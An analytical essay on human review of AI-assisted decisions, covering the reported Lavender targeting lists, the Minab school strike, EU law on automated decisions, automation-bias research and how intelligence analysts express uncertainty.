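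At first, they said, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people it had marked and judged 90 percent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the lists for general use. For suspected junior militants, officers no longer had to examine the underlying intelligence. They only had to confirm that the target was a man. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that pace, checking all 37,000 would take about 206 hours.

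The check, 20 seconds of listening to a voice, could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a civilian man. The officers mentioned relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and men who had been given a militant's old phone as people marked by mistake. Since these would mostly have been men, the check barely lowered the error rate.

Taken at face value, an error rate of 10 percent means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. There are several reasons to doubt that figure:

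- If the sample was 300 people with 30 errors, chance alone would allow a true rate of anywhere from 7 to 14 percent.
- The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also runs a civil administration, and not specifically for membership of its military wing.
- The officers said commanders lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and the system then marked police officers and civil defence workers. A test at one threshold does not give the error rate at a lower one.

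The total also looks too high. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports that pre-war American and Israeli estimates put the military wing of Hamas at 25,000 to 30,000 people. If 90 percent of the marks were right, Lavender had identified 33,300 militants. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the excess, and the estimates may have been low, but Lavender would still have had to identify nearly every militant in Gaza. It seems more likely that the 90 percent accuracy rate did not hold for the longest version of the list, or that it counted as militants people whom most armies would not call fighters.

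Two of the officers said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and several described attacking the men at home. A false match could then kill a whole family, so a 10 percent error rate understates the harm a mistake could do. Another officer defended the practice, arguing that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior fighter and so must accept some margin of error. A senior officer trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He had a point about the soldier, but the comparison doesn't show that either was good enough to justify a strike without further evidence.

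The Israeli military denies the central claims. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

A recorded lecture makes part of that denial hard to accept. In 2023 the head of an Israeli military AI centre told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the officers' claim that such a tool existed, but their testimony is the only evidence of how the army used it after October 2023. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis published by Opinio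 Juris, finds the two accounts partly compatible, because in both, software gathers information and a person approves the target. They differ over whether that person did any analysis before approving it, and an outsider would need the strike records to find out.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not published its report. Officials involved in the inquiry described its findings anonymously in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

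The error began with an outdated record. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the database.

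The old classification then went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan operations. Maven shares its origins with NGA's image-detection programme but has a much broader function. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, and much of that work now took minutes. Some personnel at US Central Command expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault.

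If this account is right, the staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the site had passed a check, although nobody had asked the software to check it. An image tile with no flag, by contrast, has at least been through a detector. After the strike, Palantir added a function that checks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found some.

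Speed and staff cuts also mattered. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian protection team from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have prevented the strike, though the playground visible in a recent satellite image would have given a reviewer good reason to question the target.

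None of this shows that a model picked the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same distinction, citing the head of Central Command, who said that people kept the final say over what to attack. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime and said that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. For now, the evidence of AI's role comes from anonymous accounts, and Pentagon officials plan to hold back their own report until after the November 2026 elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

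### When EU law counts a score as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

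An organisation could try to get around the rule by having an employee approve each output. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidance requiring meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A 20-second check of a claimant's sex would clearly not meet that standard.

Splitting the work between two organisations is another way to avoid the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. When a woman whose loan application had failed asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred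 the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the lender would have been answerable for a score it couldn't explain, while SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have had much weaker obligations to her.

The ruling applies according to how people use an output, not what its maker calls it, which is also the most sensible way to tell a lead from a ground for action. But the Court did not say how strongly a decision must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. It surely covers a bank that turns down 98 percent of applicants with poor scores and probably doesn't cover one that turns down 60 percent after reading their files, but the cases in between are open to legal dispute.

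In February 2025 the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. A formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

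That would help a customer spot a wrong address or someone else's debt, but it would not help them find out how well such scores predict missed payments.

### The AI Act and its gaps

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, public benefits and credit scoring. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the result. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. A separate article forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face search of recorded footage.

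These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems, including those for policing and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed a separate bill to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR, which would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

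The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR also leaves national security to the member states. The American and Israeli cases fall outside EU law anyway, but similar cases inside the EU would meet quite different rules:

| Similar case in the EU | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrest someone on a face match | No, but a parallel directive for police restricts fully automated decisions | Yes, from December 2027 |
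| An agency issues fraud findings by fixed rules | Yes, unless a law with safeguards authorises it | Probably not, since its definition of AI leaves out simple rule-based software |
| An army attacks a person because of a score | No | No |

A European system like MiDAS might therefore fall outside the law on AI but still break the older data protection law. The main constraint on armies is the law of war, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission applied that duty to Minab. The duty applies equally to outdated database entries and model scores, but it sets no maximum error rate or minimum review time, and courts or investigators usually apply it only after the strike.

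## What a human reviewer adds

Psychologists have compared human judgement with simple formulas since the 1950s, and their results suggest that a person who checks a good formula's answers may well make them worse. People still usually ask for a human to check the machine's work after failures like the strike on the school at Minab.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a patient would recover or a released prisoner would reoffend. The clinicians almost never did better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of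 the studies and the experts in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equal, so the formula is still preferable if it costs less.

Experts seldom enjoy hearing that a formula predicts better than they do. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout describe a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines better than expert tasters did, and quote a report that the trade's reaction was "somewhere between violent and hysterical". They limit the general rule that formulas outperform experts to cases where both have the same evidence.

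People predict less accurately than formulas from the same evidence, partly because people are inconsistent. Suppose a formula's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). An analyst weighs the evidence exactly as the formula does, but tiredness and mood add random variation to her scores. If the standard deviation of that variation is three-quarters that of the formula's scores, her correlation falls to 0.5/√(1 + 0.75²), or 0.4.

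Most of these studies compare people with formulas, which is not quite the same as having people review a formula's output. They also need verified outcomes, so they provide little evidence about ambiguous questions. But the nearest evidence for intelligence work is discouraging. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found that simple rules extrapolating from past trends predicted political and economic events better than the average expert.

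### The broken leg

Meehl allowed an exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor says he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Its designers left out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but the doctor's news is certain and makes the trip very unlikely.

Few reasons for overriding a formula are strong enough to justify it. If an output has a 95 percent chance of being right, the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 19. For a reason for doubt to make an error more likely than not, it must occur more than 19 times as often with wrong outputs as with right ones. If a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, news that he has broken his leg easily passes this test. But suppose the reviewer only has a bad feeling, which she gets three times as often about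 wrong outputs as about right ones. The odds of an error become 3 to 19, so the output still has about an 86 percent chance of being right. Her feeling is evidence of an error, but she should still accept the output unless one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

### Petrov's alarm

The best-known case of a person overriding a machine is Stanislav Petrov's. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was in command of a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. He correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellite had registered reflected sunlight as missile launches.

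Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve a barrage of missiles rather than five, he doubted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. The radar evidence was probably the least useful at first. Encyc, an online encyclopedia, points out that radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so finding none meant little for the first several minutes.

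Some invented numbers illustrate how much the other two reasons could contribute. Suppose such a system raises a false alarm like this once every five years, and a real first strike would come once in 200 years. The odds that an alarm is real are then 1 to 40. If 2 percent of real first strikes would begin with so few missiles, compared with 80 percent of false alarms, the odds fall to 1 to 1,600. Tension was high that autumn, so a Soviet officer might have thought a strike twenty times as likely. The odds would then have been 1 to 2 based on the alarm alone, and 1 to 80 after taking the number of missiles into account.

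Petrov's case resembles the broken-leg example, in which a person knows a relevant fact that the model doesn't take into account. The system showed him the missile count but didn't treat a small number as a reason to doubt the warning, and he knew that it was. His evidence was less conclusive than a doctor's report of a broken leg, and he spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut".

It is less clear how much depended on Stanislav Petrov. The Daily Kos blog post *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) says that an automatic alert had already gone to the general staff, and accounts differ on what he told his superiors. Other people would have had to interpret the warning before anyone launched a missile.

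People also remember Petrov because he was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS *Vincennes* as an override that went wrong. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry made a somewhat narrower finding, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. In both accounts the machine had the better information. To judge whether review is worthwhile, an agency needs to know how often its reviewers are right to override the machine and how often they are wrong.

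### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 40 percent of the errors and overturns 3 percent of the correct outputs. She corrects 20 errors but introduces about 28 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to about 58. If 200 of the outputs had been wrong, the same reviewer would have reduced the errors to 144.

| Wrong outputs before review, of 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong outputs after review |
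|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 33 |
| 50 | 20 | 28 | 58 |
| 70 | 28 | 28 | 70 |
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |

In general, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and o the share of correct outputs she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × o, which rearranges to:

e/(1 − e) > o/c

For this reviewer, o/c is 0.075, so she helps only if more than about 7 percent of the outputs are wrong. If an agency cuts its model's error rate from 20 percent to 5 percent, the same reviewer, working the same way, goes from improving the results to making them worse.

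That conclusion treats all errors as equally bad, and often they aren't. Suppose each output recommends a strike, and count a missed target as a loss of 1 unit and a wrongful strike as a loss of 50. Before review, the 50 wrong recommendations cause a loss of 2,500 units. After review, the 30 that remain cause a loss of 1,500, and the 28 missed targets add 28. Review raises the number of errors from 50 to 58 but cuts the loss by almost 40 percent. With this reviewer, review reduces the loss as long as more than about 0.15 percent of the recommendations are wrong.

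The gain also depends on which outputs she sees. The launcher detector's lower threshold produced 67 flags, 49 of them false. Given only those flags, she would remove about 20 false ones and, on average, wrongly reject half a real launcher. An agency could also give her the model's least certain outputs. Suppose the 100 least certain, a tenth of the total, contain 30 of the 50 errors. She would catch 12 of those and wrongly overturn about two correct outputs, leaving about 40 errors in all. If she checked every output, the number of errors would rise above 50.

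### Automation bias and unwarranted distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The staff who reportedly took the lack of a Maven alert about Minab as reassurance would have made an error of omission. Automation bias lowers the catch rate, the share of errors a reviewer catches. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to set aside an output that the evidence gives good reason to trust. It raises the overturn rate, the share of correct outputs a reviewer overturns.

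A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The 40 percent catch rate in the table would therefore probably fall as the model improved. Rarity alone also makes people miss things. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7 percent of targets that appeared in half the pictures and 30 percent of targets that appeared in 1 percent of them.

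*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. People who knew least about AI switched after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among those with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, but further knowledge seems to make them less willing. These rates include switches to the right answer, so they measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes.

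Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised switching by only about two percentage points. If that holds in real work, telling reviewers about a model's test record may barely change how they treat the model.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. The advice was wrong in only about half of these trials. When it was wrong, cadets followed it 8 percent of the time and civilians 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex and other differences.

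The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap. The cadets may also have been better at telling the aircraft apart, since they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against that explanation, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians did, when AI was more familiar.

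Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and the paper concludes that aversion is the more common fault. This figure is doubtful because the paper says it counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, yet its totals are 1,592 civilian and 516 cadet trials. The design would have produced only about 1,560 and 524 easier trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. If the totals include advice that agreed with the first answer, many of the people recorded as rejecting correct advice had already given the correct answer.

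### People and AI together

In the largest reviews of such experiments, people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person and the AI.

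The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. The same interface and the same AI accuracy produced both patterns in one set of experiments:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
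| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. The participants could hardly tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, so they had little basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject. It is therefore useful for an agency to measure a reviewer's accuracy on the task before giving her the job.

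Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline slightly inflates it, because the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance. This could explain some of the average loss, but probably not a loss as large as 0.54.

The 2024 review covered mostly older kinds of AI. Its successor, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draws on 420 papers about generative AI, including language models. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. In the much smaller set of results that also included AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the task, though this comparison can't show that dividing the work was the cause. AI agents found the studies and extracted their results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so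 the exact figures deserve some caution. But they broadly agree with the earlier review, which used almost entirely different studies, so the pattern is less likely to be an artefact.

Two randomised trials with doctors show how much the task matters. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those with conventional resources scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a 2025 trial, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care, a task where several answers may be reasonable. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone. Both trials used a model that is now old, so neither shows how doctors would do with a current one.

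Specialists can also misjudge how much an output adds to what they know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although both came partly from the same image.

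Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 10 percent, and the radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by five. The AI's prediction, considered alone, would also multiply them by five. If she treats the two as independent, she will estimate the probability at 74 percent. But the AI's prediction may be based on the same shadow. If it therefore multiplies the odds by only a further 1.4, the correct probability is 44 percent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to a person or to the AI than to a person with AI assistance.

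There is much less evidence about national security staff. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They gave cadets ten seconds to identify a drawing of an aircraft, which is very different from giving an analyst a day to write a report. The analyst has more time to look for contrary evidence but may never learn whether she was right.

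### Green's critique and the reply

Many laws require human review. The European Corporate Governance Institute cites a Canadian directive that gives a person the final say in high-impact federal decisions, and a Washington State law on face recognition that requires a reviewer with authority to change the decision.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight they require. It argues that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the reviewer when asked whether a system is safe, and the supplier can blame the reviewer when the system fails. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Green and Kak, 2021) adds that agencies often bring in algorithms to make up for human weaknesses, then ask those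 same humans to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

The reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets would fit Green's argument well, although Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. The Fargo police case fits it too, because the rule that a face match is only a lead let police forces adopt the software with some confidence but did not keep Angela Lipps out of jail.

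Defenders of human review reply that removing the reviewer leaves the flawed system in place with one less check. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* made this case when the British government proposed dropping Article 22 of the GDPR. It warned that wrong or discriminatory data can reinforce itself and that most people can't follow how the algorithms work. Michigan's experience gives this argument some support, since its fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff had played a part. When most outputs are wrong, as the fully automated findings were, even a mediocre reviewer will usually correct more errors than they introduce.

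Human involvement also gives the accused person someone to talk to. A claimant may know that her employer mistyped her wages, which is the kind of decisive fact the program lacked. A chance to reply before the penalty could have revealed such facts, provided the notice reached her and somebody read her answer. The target of an air strike cannot reply, so the reviewer has to look for such facts without the target's help.

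Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any human oversight they rely on works, and submit both for public approval before they adopt the system. Walter (2023), writing about the draft EU AI Act, similarly recommends human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case concerned. The two sides differ mainly over what to do while that evidence is missing. Green would hold back the system, which seems right for fraud penalties, since a state can keep processing claims as before. That approach is harder to apply to a missile warning system already running, where removing the officer on duty would mean trusting the alarm even more. Public approval is also difficult when the system is secret, though a legislature's intelligence committee could do part of the job.

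### When review helps

The arithmetic and the experiments suggest that a useful reviewer needs four things, the most important being information the model lacks. If she sees only the image the model saw, she will tend to repeat its errors or add her own inconsistency. She is more likely to help if she can phone the base, read the agent's report or check the date of the record. People are generally better at gathering evidence than at combining it, so an agency might ask reviewers to record a specific new fact whenever they override an output. This would discourage overrides based only on a feeling, but it would also have discouraged Petrov from relying on a feeling, as he partly did.

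Looking for such facts takes time. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (reported in Ford School, 2025). At 20 seconds each, one person can review 1,000 outputs in less than six hours. At ten minutes each, the same work takes 167 hours, or about a day for 21 people. An agency that can't afford that many reviewers could send them only the 100 least certain outputs, which two people could nearly finish in a day.

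A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. If commanders complain about every lost target but never ask about wrongful approvals, she will learn to approve. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him afterwards for failing to fill in the log, which was unlikely to encourage the next officer to do as he did.

Finally, someone has to find out whether past overrides were right. In the example with 50 errors, the reviewer made about 48 overrides, and 20 of them (41 percent) were right. With 200 errors, she made 104, and 80 (77 percent) were right. When both kinds of error are equally bad, review helps if more than half of the overrides are right, so an agency can tell whether it helps without knowing the model's error rate. If letting a wrong output through is fifty times as bad as overturning a correct one, review helps if more than about 2 percent of the overrides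 are right.

Checking overrides is easy for aircraft counts and much harder for refused strikes, because nobody may ever learn who was in the targeted house. To find out, the agency would have to keep collecting information on people it decided not to attack. Overrides also don't show how many errors the reviewer let through. To measure that, an agency can plant outputs it knows to be wrong, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 28 and 54 percent. The agency can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so the test doesn't measure whether she would notice a new kind.

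## How uncertainty reaches the people who decide

A reviewer may find that a launcher detector is wrong about most of the objects it flags. That finding helps a minister only if it reaches the page he reads, which may have room for only two sentences about it. British and American analysts have standard ways of stating doubt this briefly, but they developed them for human judgements and now have to fit machine outputs into them.

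### Words for probability

Analysts in the UK and the US choose from a fixed list of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. The British list, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The American list is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive allows two sets of terms, and the table gives one of them.

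| British term | Approximate range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
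| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The British and American lists of probability terms mostly agree, but a 42 percent chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British list and "unlikely" on the American one. The British ranges also leave gaps, so no term covers 52 percent. The gaps probably do little harm, since the limits are approximate and few analysts can tell a 20 percent chance from a 25 percent one.

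The width of the ranges matters more at the two ends of the British scale. "Almost certain" covers both claims that are wrong one time in 20 and claims that are wrong one time in 1,000. In the earlier strike example, a commander needed a probability of 98 percent to act, or 99.9 percent if a reviewer could check the target first. He could not tell from "almost certain" whether the probability had reached either figure. At the other end, "remote chance" covers both a 4 percent chance of an attack, which would justify expensive precautions, and a one-in-a-million chance.

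The UK government prefers to express uncertainty in words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 percent would look more precise than it is. The US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976. The British argument is good for a judgement about a foreign leader's plans, but weaker for a detector that an agency has checked thousands of times, because the agency has measured the percentage and would lose information by replacing it with a word.

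### Probability and confidence

A probability term describes how likely a claim is to be true, while a confidence rating describes how sound and stable the basis for that probability is. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where possible, what would reduce the uncertainty.

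Suppose two analysts each judge that a military build-up is 70 percent likely to be an exercise. One has records of 100 similar build-ups, 70 of which were exercises. The other has records of only ten, seven of which were exercises. If none of the next five build-ups is an exercise, the first analyst's figure falls to 67 percent, which is still "likely", while the second analyst's falls to 47 percent, a "realistic possibility". At the start, the two should have reported the same probability, but the first should have reported higher confidence.

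A minister who must decide tonight should treat both reports alike, because her decision depends on whether the probability is high enough to act. If she can wait, she has more reason to do so with the second report, because new information could easily change its probability.

Analysts and their readers sometimes confuse probability with confidence, often by leaving doubts about a source out of the probability. Suppose an agent reports that a government has ordered an attack. The chance of an attack is 90 percent if the agent is genuine and 20 percent if he is making it up, and the analyst thinks there is a 75 percent chance that he is genuine. The probability of an attack is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 72.5 percent, which is "likely". If the analyst writes "highly likely, low confidence" instead, the reader has to adjust the probability for doubts about the agent without knowing these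 numbers.

Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This rules out "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", which a hurried reader could take to mean that an attack is very unlikely.

### Why the rules changed after Iraq

In 2004 the Butler Review examined Britain's intelligence on Iraq's weapons. It found that several key judgements by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the government's most senior assessments, had not properly reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence. The best-known example was a claim that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The review said the committee should not have included the claim without stating what kind of weapon it was thought to refer to.

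In response, the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which the Joint Intelligence Organisation dates to 2005. The PHIA's team sets standards for more than 1,700 analysts. The Yardstick began before these reforms, when Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s. Analysts across government now use an updated version. In 2016, the Chilcot Inquiry put some of the responsibility on decision-makers, stressing that they must understand how robust the evidence is.

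The American rules have a similar history. The October 2002 estimate that covered the aluminium tubes used confidence levels without explaining what they meant. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to have their reports evaluated, partly on whether they expressed uncertainty properly. ODNI followed with Directive 203 in 2007 and approved revisions in 2015 and 2023, according to its web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

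These rules deal mainly with how analysts report a judgement. If the agencies that misread the tubes had used a probability yardstick in 2002, they might have stated the same wrong judgement more clearly, as "highly likely". The directive also addresses analysts' reasoning, expecting them to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, and assess plausible alternatives. A classifier's score includes none of this, so the analyst has to add it.

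### What senior officials wanted from AI

The most direct evidence of how senior officials react to AI in assessments comes from a British study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the Joint Intelligence Committee, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned it from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). The study drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and on a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election using outputs from a plausible but fictitious classifier.

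The officials trusted AI more to identify events, which is a well-defined question, than to determine their causes, which is an ambiguous one. For example, a classifier might establish that thousands of accounts posted the same false video, but not that a foreign government was trying to change the result. The officials would use such an output to start an inquiry and decide what to collect next, but not as the only basis for high-stakes action.

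All of the officials were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources that people could interpret. This is a reasonable request if the second source is independent of the model. But a source can be easy to understand and still be wrong, as many of the sources on Iraq were. The officials also examined the AI outputs much more closely than they usually examined other intelligence. Whether that was wise depends on whether the AI or the other intelligence is more often right, and an exercise with a fictitious system can't show that.

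The officials differed in how much technical detail they wanted. A few asked how the model had been trained, how its developers had evaluated it and where it had been used before. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One official said, "I know so little about AI", and did not feel confident enough to decide.

Only sixteen people took part, so even if they had all answered separately, up to 17 percent of similar officials could reject a view that no participant disputed. The participants also talked to one another, so their views were not independent, and Hughes and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when researchers are watching. The exercise took place in January 2024, before most officials had used language models much at work, and Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became more familiar.

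The later experiment with West Point cadets measured what people do, not just what they say they want, but did not involve written assessments. The CETaS study did not cover operational and tactical decisions, such as whether to board a ship, where there is less time to ask for corroboration.

### From many measures to one rating

Hughes and colleagues expect analysts to have several measures of a model's performance, together with information about who built it and where its training data came from. The measures might include its precision, the share of flags that are right, and its recall, the share of targets it catches. A minister has no time for all of these, so the study proposes to reduce them in stages:

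1. The analyst summarises the measures as the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
2. She combines accuracy and consistency into one "statistical confidence" rating.
3. The rating helps her choose a Yardstick term and write the statement of analytical confidence.

The study doesn't give a formula for either of the first two steps, but the launcher detector from the first example can illustrate how they might work. At its lower threshold, it flagged 18 of the 20 launchers and 49 empty tiles, so it was right about 949 of the 1,000 tiles, an accuracy of 94.9 percent. If its accuracy had stayed between 94 and 96 percent every month for two years, most people would give it a high rating.

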